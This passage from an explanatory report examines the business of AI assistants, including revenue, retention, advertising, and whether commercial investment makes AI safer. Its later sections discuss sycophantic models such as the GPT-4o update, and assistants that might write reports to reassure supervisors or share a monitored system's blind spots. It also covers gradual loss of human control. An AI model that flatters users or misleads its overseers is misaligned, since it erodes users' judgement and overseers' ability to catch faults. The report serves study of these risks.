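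The experiments on persuasion measured what models said to people, so they reveal little about the risk of filtering, which affects what people never see. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that the information people come across also shapes which political issues they consider important, so a filter can influence them without arguing for anything. This influence also doesn't depend on a relevant conversation taking place. If a man asks his assistant to leave out articles that favour immigration, he may never see the argument that would have changed his mind, even if every article he reads is accurate.

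## Why do companies invest in personal assistants?

An assistant that chooses what people read can also choose which shops, airlines and insurers they hear about, so those businesses have a reason to pay the company that runs it. So far, though, Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from subscriptions and from charging businesses to use their models.

### Who pays

Anthropic depends mainly on business customers. In October 2026 it published its accounts in a Form S-1, which American companies file before first selling shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It came from subscriptions and metered usage, where customers pay according to how much they use the models.

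An amended version of the filing shows that about 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 each supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, in the year to September, according to Sacra, a research firm. They spent an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, spending an average of about $230 each, or $19 a month. These smaller customers probably include developers and small firms as well as people who use Claude for themselves.

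Programming seems to account for much of what employers spend. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI has many individual users but is losing money. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter.

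Annualised revenue, also called a run rate, projects recent income over a full year. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding income from active subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products. The result can be very different from its revenue for a calendar year. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion. This is probably a run rate, since the audited accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* show $13.07 billion.

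Advertising is a newer source of income. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. The $3 billion figure includes a shopping peak that may not last.

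OpenAI's $3 billion ad run rate is only 6% of its total run rate and less than $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. In April, OpenAI expected ads to bring in $2.5 billion in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. If the run rate rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in only about $1 billion that year. Some advertising agencies complained in August that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Others evidently wanted to try them, because the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

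Commissions could bring in more per user than ads do. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each sale. If the fee were 2%, OpenAI would earn $10 on a $500 washing machine, over three times what ads now bring in from an average user in a year. OpenAI's announcements about its advertising business include no figure for commissions, so it is hard to tell whether they are a real source of income yet.

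The place where people start looking for things can be worth even more. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google. An assistant that answers questions or books flights becomes that starting point instead. Google's spending on Gemini and AI Overviews therefore partly protects its existing search advertising business.

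Other large companies have reasons to offer an assistant that makes no profit by itself. Apple sells phones, and a better Siri gives people a reason to keep buying them. In January 2026, Apple announced that future versions of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. Amazon includes its newer assistant, Alexa+, in Prime membership, which encourages people to shop with Amazon. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

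### Money for assistants and money for AI

The enormous sums in the news are mostly investments in AI generally rather than in personal assistants. Anthropic has signed seven contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It can't cancel 70% of that amount, so it owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

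The contract totals do not show how much of this is for personal assistants. Companies can use the same data centres to answer a student's question, write software for a bank and train the next model. The products are also becoming harder to tell apart. In September, Anthropic began merging its chat assistant with Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work, so one subscription may now cover both kinds of use.

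OpenAI's accounts have the same limitation. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, but the accounts don't show which product the Microsoft payments were for. At Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, assistants are part of much larger businesses in advertising, phones and shopping.

Two figures come closer to isolating revenue from personal assistants. The first is ChatGPT's advertising income, all of which comes from an assistant. The second is the 26% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from smaller customers, which is roughly the most that individuals could have contributed. The corresponding costs aren't available for either figure, so nobody outside these companies can calculate whether personal assistants make a profit.

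Some returns on AI investment do not depend on assistants' users. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rijo reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from that stake than it earned from advertising.

### What a loyal user is worth

Companies with such large fixed costs need customers to stay, but most individual users can leave whenever they like. The research firm PitchBook (2026) describes retention in consumer AI as "behavioral rather than contractual".

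Suppose a subscriber brings in $5 a month after the cost of running the assistant, and 95% of subscribers stay from each month to the next. The average subscriber is then worth

5 + (5 × 0.95) + (5 × 0.95²) + … = 5 / (1 − 0.95) = $100.

If 97% stay, the value is 5/0.03, or about $167.

| Monthly retention | Average stay | Value of a subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 months | $50 |
| 95% | 20 months | $100 |
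| 97% | 33 months | $167 |
| 98% | 50 months | $250 |

The company would have to raise its monthly margin from $5 to $8.33 to gain as much as it would by raising monthly retention from 95% to 97%. The formula somewhat overstates the gain from retention, because money is worth less the later it arrives. If the company discounts future income by 1% a month, a customer is worth $84 at 95% retention and $126 at 97%, a gain of 50% instead of 67%.

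Small improvements in retention are still very valuable. A feature that raises retention from 95% to 95.5% adds about $11 per subscriber, or $111 million for a company with 10 million subscribers. The same feature is worth much less among free users, who bring in perhaps 25 cents a month from ads before costs. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to earn more ad revenue from free users or turn them into subscribers.

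An assistant's memory can raise retention by improving its answers and by making it harder for users to leave. Suppose a woman who takes nine medicines has consulted her assistant for two years, and it has notes on her doses, her side effects and what her doctor has already tried. If entering this into a rival assistant would take her three hours, and she values her time at $15 an hour, switching costs her $45. A rival worth $3 a month more to her would need 15 months to make up for that, so she may reasonably stay with the worse product. The cost of switching rises as she tells her assistant more.

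Habit also makes users less likely to leave, even when an assistant has no stored notes about them. Someone who opens the same app for every question never compares it with another. People tend to send ChatGPT more messages the longer they have used it, and heavier users have more routines to change if they leave.

Pleasing answers also help keep users. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, and a higher share of Claude users' ratings were thumbs up when a conversation had the potential to disempower them. A company that compares two versions of an assistant and keeps the one people return to may select for flattery without noticing, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

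Most people who keep using a product do so because it is useful, and a high retention rate is not evidence of manipulation. But the company earns the same $167 whether people stay for good answers or for answers that only seem good.

### What users can't see

Economists distinguish products by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge the colour of a shirt before paying for it, and the taste of a meal while eating it. A credence good is a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, with repairs as a leading example. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

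An AI summary is close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. A reader can check the summary in principle, but checking takes the work that the summary was meant to save. If each page took three minutes to check, a reader would need 24 minutes to check the eight pages that a typical AI Overview cites, compared with half a minute to read the summary.

Users discover some mistakes when they act on an answer, as when a programmer's code fails or a traveller finds that the restaurant has closed. An assistant is a credence good mainly when nothing that happens later exposes the mistake, as with a summary of a drug trial, advice about a quarrel or an account of what a politician believes. Newspapers and doctors present the same problem. But readers usually know which newspaper they are reading and can compare it with others, while each assistant's answer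 is private and may be generated only once.

The effect of this on a company's income depends on how many errors users notice. For each user,

rise in retention = errors avoided × share noticed × effect of each noticed error.

Suppose an assistant makes ten errors a month in its answers to one user. She notices one in ten, and each error she notices makes her one percentage point less likely to stay. Halving the errors would raise retention by 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 percentage points. If retention starts at 95%, that is worth about $11 to the company. If she noticed half of the errors, the same improvement would raise retention by 2.5 points and be worth $100.

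So the company earns least from fixing errors the user doesn't notice, even though she is most likely to act on those. A friendlier tone that raised retention by one point would add $25, more than twice as much as halving the errors. Checking each answer against its sources can also make the assistant slower, and if the delay loses half a point of retention, the company gains nothing from the improved accuracy.

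A user who is mistaken may think less of an assistant for answering correctly. If she believes that antibiotics cure flu, for example, she may take the correction for an error. Users can also treat length as a sign of quality, since longer explanations made participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues more confident.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation covers only what the market rewards. A real company's staff may care about accuracy for its own sake, but to act on that, the company has to spend money on something most of its individual users won't notice.

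### What pushes companies towards accuracy

Reputation can protect users who never check an assistant's answers themselves. Journalists and researchers test assistants on the news, and a company whose assistant does badly may lose customers who never noticed an error. But these tests work best on questions with clear answers, and a user can learn little from a good average score about the particular summary she is reading. Scandals also tend to concern faults that anyone can see, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, which users noticed within days because it was in the tone of the replies.

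Business customers put stronger pressure on Anthropic to reduce mistakes. A bank that spends $2.2 million a year on Claude can test it on a thousand of its own documents and move to a competitor if it makes too many mistakes. Anthropic seems to take this seriously, since its filing lists fabricated outputs among the risks to its business. Sacra's figure for net revenue retention implies that existing customers now spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, which would be unlikely if mistakes cost them more than Claude saved.

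Individuals and businesses use the same models, so individuals benefit when AI companies improve them. But businesses mostly measure whether the work gets done. An employer can count bugs and hours saved, but this month's results won't show that an employee is losing the ability to find bugs herself. A bank has no reason to test whether Claude sides too readily with one partner in a couple's quarrel. Business customers therefore reward accuracy in the tasks they pay for, which may do little for users' understanding or judgement.

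Liability works best when harm is easy to trace. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. He had a screenshot of the answer, and he had lost a definite sum of money. A patient who never learned that a drug trial excluded people like him has no such record and no definite loss. Families have also brought wrongful death lawsuits over chatbots, which could make companies more careful with vulnerable users but are less likely to affect small distortions spread across millions of conversations.

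The cost of serving heavy users is another restraint. With a flat subscription, every extra reply costs the company money and earns nothing, so it should not want people to chat for longer than they need to. Yet heavy users may also be more loyal. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company 3 cents:

- A user who receives 200 replies a month leaves a margin of $14. At 90% retention, she is worth $140.
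- A user who receives 400 replies leaves a margin of only $8. If her habit raises her retention to 96%, she is worth $200.

At 93% retention, the heavier user would be worth only $114, and the company would prefer the lighter one. Whether a subscription discourages excessive use therefore depends on how strongly use builds loyalty, which companies know from their own data but seldom publish. Usage limits, which Anthropic's filing lists as subject to change, reduce the cost of the heaviest users without making the habit less valuable to the company.

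Metered pricing has the opposite problem, because companies earn more from longer answers and more steps, but customers push back. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a risk that businesses would rebel against AI costs. By October, Anthropic was telling investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous model. Businesses can see their bills, so AI companies have to compete on price more than on whether their summaries leave things out.

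### With and without advertising

Advertising makes extra use profitable if the ads earn more than the replies cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken opposite positions on whether assistants should carry ads.

OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. Someone who can't afford a subscription may be better off with ads than without an assistant. In surveys cited by Communicate, a marketing publication, roughly four in five people said they would accept ads in return for free AI. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and advertisers don't see people's conversations. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

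Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even separate, labelled ads would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but points out that advertising incentives have tended to expand once a product has them.

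As the retention figures show, companies that sell subscriptions, including Anthropic, also want people to come back. The difference is that longer and more frequent conversations cost a subscription business money, while they can earn an advertising business more.

The promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because advertisers pay for large audiences and Anthropic has a smaller one. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, considers Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside investors could not simply outvote them to introduce advertising, though the founders could still change their minds.

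Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial pressure could erode the company's rules as it did Facebook's, according to Communicate. In May 2025, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, Digiday reports.

The central promises had not changed by the end of August 2026, but the advertising business had. Most campaigns are now billed by the click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. Advertisers can upload their own target audiences and put code on their websites that tracks what people do after seeing an ad. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. "Native" advertising usually resembles the content around it, which would be hard to reconcile with a clear separation between ads and answers.

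In January, OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes this promise but doubts that a company earning money from ads can avoid wanting more ads. The section on long-term value in the February announcement describes how ads can help people discover products and doesn't repeat the promise. The announcement refers back to the January principles, though, so the omission isn't evidence that OpenAI has abandoned them.

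There is little public evidence on whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This only weakly supports its claim that ads don't influence answers, because people who can't judge an answer's accuracy are unlikely to notice that an advertiser has influenced it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* calls for regular independent audits and strict separation between the teams that improve ads and those that train the model.

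Because users can turn off ads, such an audit would be fairly simple. An auditor could open a thousand free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask all of them the same questions about mattresses, loans and holidays. If the accounts with ads recommended advertisers' products more often, OpenAI's claim would be false. Comparing free users with subscribers would be misleading, since the two groups may get different models.

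A company has an obvious motive to let its assistant sway what users buy. In the San Diego study, AI summaries of positive reviews made people much keener to buy than the reviews themselves did, and an advertiser would pay a great deal for that difference. But the hidden political arguments in Velez and colleagues' experiment put some users off the assistant. If hidden advertising does the same, a company would have to weigh the extra income against the loss of users.

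The audit could still miss influence that builds gradually through training. If a man asks how to speed up his old laptop, ChatGPT could suggest deleting some programs, which earns nothing, or comparing new laptops, which might lead to a click on an ad. Both answers are accurate, and neither needs to name an advertiser. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on the behavior of users who see ads, and counted clicks as a sign of a helpful conversation, the second kind of answer could become more common in every account, including those with ads turned off.

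## Does commercial investment in assistants make AI safer?

Preference training could teach ChatGPT to steer people towards new laptops. It is also a method of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what a person or institution wants. A company that sells an assistant therefore pays for some alignment research, even if nobody there worries about dangerous AI. It also pays for more capable models and whatever else keeps customers. Whether this makes AI safer depends on which of these effects is largest and which dangers people want to avoid.

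### Does a useful product pay for alignment research?

Companies have a commercial reason to make assistants follow instructions, since customers won't buy ones that don't. The hopeful view is that this investment also produces methods for controlling far more capable systems, whose mistakes could do much more harm than a bad answer.

Some safety researchers agree that companies will pay for such work but doubt that it will prevent a catastrophe. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scored ten fields by how much further work in them would help stop AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. Preference learning, which studies how AI systems can learn what people want, scored 1 out of 10, the joint lowest. Critch also scored how neglected each field was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. Preference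 learning's neglect score fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and he expected it to reach 0 by 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

Critch expected companies to use preference learning mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads. Better alignment would also bring powerful systems to market sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties on their use. Even if every system obeyed its own user, many users and systems acting together could produce a disaster. He gave 8 out of 10 to interpretability, which tries to make a model's reasoning understandable to people, partly because governments can learn from such research what they can reasonably demand of companies.

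Several alignment researchers disagreed in the comments. Paul Christiano, first author of a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, pointed to a more direct benefit. The results could be very bad if AI systems become much more competent than people and pursue things nobody wants, and developers are less likely to build such a system if they can control what their systems are trying to do.

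Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. They were discussing research on robustness, which aims to keep systems working when conditions change. Critch thinks a company waits until its system is reliable enough, so better research mostly leads to an earlier release. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better research also makes the released system more reliable. Both arguments apply to preference learning too.

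A hypothetical product scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed, and both scores rise by 2 points a month. A discovery then adds 6 points to its reliability score.

| The company releases the product when | Without the discovery | With the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 95 (Critch) | after 7.5 months, reliability 95 | after 4.5 months, reliability 95 |
| reliability and speed add up to 180 (Christiano) | after 7.5 months, reliability 95 | after 6 months, reliability 98 |

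OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, despite some testers' doubts, fits Christiano's rule better. But under that rule, if the discovery had added 6 points to speed instead, the company would still have released the product after 6 months, with a reliability of only 92. Commercial research that makes an assistant more appealing can therefore lead a company to release it when it is less reliable.

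Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that Critch's plan depends on work very close to preference learning. If a government requires AI systems to be fair, someone has to turn that vague requirement into a training signal. Shah expected that within a decade such methods would ensure that language models almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. He agreed that companies have strong reasons to align their products, but he still put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future.

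Six years later, Critch looks right about commercial interest in preference learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) named personal assistants as a coming use of it, and these assistants now have more than a billion users. Critch's forecast that the field would no longer be neglected by 2030 is more doubtful. By his definition, that requires enough technical progress as well as enough interest, and models trained on people's preferences still tend to flatter them.

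Some evidence also supports Shah. Cheng and colleagues used preference training to make models leave personal judgements to the user, although a reward model scored the resulting replies poorly. Developers can therefore use preference training for aims that the market does not reward, if they decide to pursue them.

Critch was advising researchers on where their own effort would make a difference, which is a separate question from whether commercial investment helps overall. If companies already spend a billion dollars on a problem, another million from a charity will change little, but the billion may still have mattered. His argument that industry would do the work anyway supports the claim that revenue from assistants pays for alignment research. He disputes how much that research protects anyone from catastrophe. The commercial success of assistants has not tested this, because nobody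 can yet tell whether methods that work on today's models will control much more capable ones.

### Harms that customers don't complain about

For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences and found that the number of papers on safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. But of roughly 18,000 papers on all subjects in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. The search found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people stop practising.

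They also searched the technical documents that developers published with seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents regularly discussed hate speech, illegal content and factual errors, and increasingly cyberattacks and weapons, but they discussed the effects of relying on the models much less.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they admit draw heavily on their own perceptions:

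- Companies give priority to harms that the law already covers.
- Companies also fix what makes customers distrust a product or feel uncomfortable with it, whereas encouraging people to use it less would cost them money.
- A toxic reply is visible in a single piece of text, but the loss of a skill may take months to appear.
- Researchers who need to publish choose problems where they can expect quick progress.
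- Academic research follows industry, which has more money and computing power and attracts much of the talent.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the main obstacle is that dependence is hard to measure, a good test for it should lead to more research and better products. If the obstacle is lost income, companies will have little reason to use the test. China may provide evidence on the role of law. In 2026, its regulators announced provisional measures for human-like AI services that include time limits and mental health risk assessments. If Chinese developers now begin to study dependence more than others do, that will support the legal explanation.

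The count of 10 papers is rough. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only titles and abstracts, and did not check by hand whether the matches were relevant. Their published keyword list includes "over-reliance" but not "overreliance" or "sycophancy". Researchers who study people also often publish elsewhere, as Bastani and colleagues did with their experiment in Turkish schools. But even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, there would be only about 100, or 5% of the safety papers.

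Companies sometimes study these harms, even though few papers at technical conferences do. At Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin studied programmers' skills, and OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that people in that study who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Companies have less reason to act on such findings, because users can't fully judge an assistant's quality even after using it and tend to approve of answers that flatter them.

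Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that a system or institution that understands people's preferences very well could satisfy their short-term wishes to gain their trust, then exploit that trust in ways those people would later regret. On this view, better preference learning could make a product more dangerous if the product lacks the right aims.

### Can assistants help people oversee AI?

Assistants might also make AI safer by helping people supervise it. AI systems can already produce more work than anyone can read. An assistant could go through a million records of what a system did and direct a supervisor to the twenty that matter.

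Critch and Krueger call this kind of help AI-assisted deliberation, in which AI helps people think through information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. Interpretability research tries to present a system's reasoning in a form people can understand. AI-assisted deliberation would also help them think about that reasoning, including arguments too complex to discover alone. With this help, the people in charge of a powerful system would be less likely to overlook a dangerous flaw in it.

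They compare the person in charge to a busy executive. Expert advisers make it much easier for her to evaluate important choices, but because she relies on them, they can manipulate her, deliberately or by accident. The danger is greatest when she most needs their help, because she would hardly need advice that she could easily check.

There is some early evidence that discussion with an assistant can improve decisions. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people assessed graduate applications with an assistant that identified where they disagreed with it, discussed those points and could change its own recommendation. The results suggested that this could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the assistant more appropriately. The study was exploratory and used models that are now old. Judging an AI system with an assistant's help is also harder than judging an applicant,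 because the assistant may share the system's faults.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose one AI system in ten has a dangerous fault, and that a good assistant detects 90% of such faults and raises a false alarm about 10% of sound systems. If it reports that a system is safe, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

But if the assistant runs on the same model as the system, it may have the same blind spot and miss the fault every time. If it still raises false alarms about 10% of sound systems, the chance of a fault after a favourable report is

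0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%,

which is slightly higher than before the review. The two reports could be identical, so the supervisor can't tell from reading one whether the risk is 1% or 11%. Asking the same assistant to check again would not help.

She needs some evidence that hasn't passed through the assistant. For instance, she could read a random sample of the system's actions herself. If a faulty system misbehaves in 2% of its actions and she can recognise misbehaviour when she sees it, a sample of 150 will include at least one bad action with a probability of

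1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

She has to draw the sample without the assistant's help, because it could leave out the bad records. She should also read the records before the assistant's report, for the same reason that a police officer should write down what happened before opening an AI-written draft.

A sample of 150 is of little use for ruling out rare disasters. Critch calculates that to be even 55% sure that a million operations will all be safe, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. And no one can safely run a trial to see whether a system would overthrow human society. Critch and Krueger therefore want mathematical proofs of safety alongside experiments. When the stakes are very high, they also recommend hiding some checks from the developers until the end, because developers who can see every check may fix only the faults those checks detect.

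Commercial assistants have some of the abilities this work requires, such as summarising long documents and answering follow-up questions. But a model that explains things well can also be good at misleading people. Costello and colleagues found that their altered version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it refuted them. An assistant trained on supervisors' ratings may learn to write reports that reassure the supervisors. Critch and Krueger think avoiding this may require a definition of "misleading" precise enough to test for, which satisfaction scores don't provide.

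### The same money pays for more capable models

Income from assistants helps pay for both the next generation of models and research on controlling them. A model that makes a better assistant may also be better at dangerous tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress depends on personal assistants. Smaller customers supply only about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so it could probably finance much of its research from large business customers alone. OpenAI has far more individual users but spends more than it earns, so it needs investors. Its assistant can help attract them by showing that people will use and pay for its products. If investors value a company at 20 times its annual revenue and it sells 5% of its shares each year, an extra $1 billion in annual revenue lets it raise another $1 billion a year. Some investors might have invested anyway, hoping that AI will automate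 office work.

Faster progress would be less worrying if everything that makes AI safe sped up equally. Suppose dangerous systems are six years away, and the research needed to control them and the treaty needed to govern them will each take five years. If more money makes all research 50% faster, the dangerous systems arrive in four years and the safety research is ready in about three years and four months. But the treaty still takes five years, so it comes a year too late. Research on dependence has a similar problem, because more money can't shorten a study that needs to follow pupils for five years.

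This is the main reason Critch gives for thinking that even successful alignment research could be unhelpful. Christiano is more hopeful and points out that well-aligned AI might help people negotiate and draft agreements. If so, the treaty in the example might also take less time. More capable models can also help safety researchers, since some problems may not appear in weaker ones. But that benefit depends on companies pausing to study the problems they find, and a company that needs next year's revenue has a reason not to pause.

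### Could people lose influence gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI system seizes it and no person misuses AI. Most warnings about catastrophe involve one of those two scenarios. The paper first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these institutions also need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and keep them fairly content. Cultures need people too, since even a harmful ideology can't survive if it destroys all its followers.

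Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work, employers that keep relying on people will lose business to those that use AI. Workers will then lose income and bargaining power. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

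People might stay comfortable through all this while gradually losing influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy that AI systems use more profitably. Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because a system that does exactly what an employer wants still replaces the employee.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to personal assistants mainly through culture. They expect people to receive news, advice and companionship increasingly through AI, which would make it harder for people to steer their own culture. They also expect people and firms to invest less in human skills that AI may soon replace, which would make people more dependent on AI and speed up the transition. But the argument depends mostly on AI replacing workers, so the software companies buy for their offices may matter more than an assistant that helps someone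 choose a film. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote can still vote, though perhaps less independently.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, the income will go to the companies' owners, who are people, and governments could tax it. For example, if workers now receive 60 of every 100 units an economy produces, and AI triples output while eliminating wages, a 50% tax would raise 150 units to share among everyone, far more than the 60 workers earned before. But people would then depend on the government to keep paying, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive in that situation. Elections would still put pressure on governments, so the outcome depends on how well democracy survives when the state no longer needs its citizens' work.

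The notes also argue that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would see the danger coming, because they could ask truthful assistants about it. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and a gradual process would give them time to respond. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, but the objection identifies a real gap in the argument, since Kulveit and colleagues explain how ordinary workers would lose power much better than they explain how the people who own the machines would.

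The prospect of truthful advice from assistants is less reassuring given what is known about current ones. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to mistake agreement for fairness, so a president might dismiss an assistant as biased if it warned him about his own policies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a possible future in which most people choose assistants that play down the danger, while companies sell them products that flatter and manipulate them in increasingly subtle ways.

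Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that societies rarely drift towards disaster without resistance. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it. People act on what they expect, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Fear of powerful AI could therefore cause political conflict before the technology has the effects people fear. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity".

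Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that economic pressure would undermine political and cultural resistance. Jedlička is still right that they give resistance little room. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update after users complained, so people can sometimes make a company reverse a decision. But flattery, which users can see in an assistant's messages, is easier to notice than a loss of influence over the government. The conflicts Jedlička expects could also be dangerous themselves.

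### Safer for whom, and from what?

An assistant that always does what its user wants may be safe for the user but dangerous for everyone else, because some users want to defraud people. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who replied to Critch, warned that if developers learn to align AI with individuals faster than they learn to align it with society, a small group could gain absolute power and abuse it. The effect of commercial investment on safety therefore depends on whether the aim is to protect users, society or humanity's survival.

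| Claim | Effect on the user | Effect on society | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products pay for alignment research | Safer, where users notice faults | Mixed, since obedient systems also serve people with bad aims | Lower, if the methods work on much more capable systems |
| The market rewards approval | Less safe | Less safe, if many people share the same errors | Higher, if supervisors trust systems that reassure them |
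| Assistants help people oversee AI | Small | Safer, with independent checks | Lower, with independent checks |
| Revenue finances more capable models | Better help, but perhaps more reliance | Less time to adapt | Higher, unless safety work speeds up enough |
| Reliance weakens human influence | Small at first | Less safe | Higher, if people cannot reverse it |

The evidence is strongest on safety for users, and it is mixed. Commercial pressure has probably helped make assistants more accurate and more obedient, but it does much less to reduce flattery, lost skills and other harms that satisfied customers don't report. Safety for society depends a lot on whether governments and independent researchers can check what assistants do.

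The claim that investment in assistants reduces the risk of catastrophe has the weakest support. It holds only if alignment methods keep working on systems far more capable than today's products, and the same investment speeds up the development of those systems. So far, these methods have mostly had to work where mistakes could be reversed, because a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot and try again.

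## What reduces dependence and distortion?

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and complained, but lost skills and false beliefs need remedies that don't depend on users complaining. Most remedies researchers have tested change what the user sees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts these remedies into those that help users judge how reliable the AI system is and those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves.

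### Why general warnings do so little

The simplest remedy is a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested on medical students in a randomised trial (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 2026). The warning did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses, according to a review of 18 studies by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026).

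The review distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A reader can be suspicious and still not check, or can check and miss the error. In one reviewed study, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims influenced them as much as before. A sceptical reader knows that some answers are wrong and needs to know which ones. If a warning only makes her distrust every answer equally, she may do worse, like the woman who rejected a random fifth of her assistant's answers about medicines.

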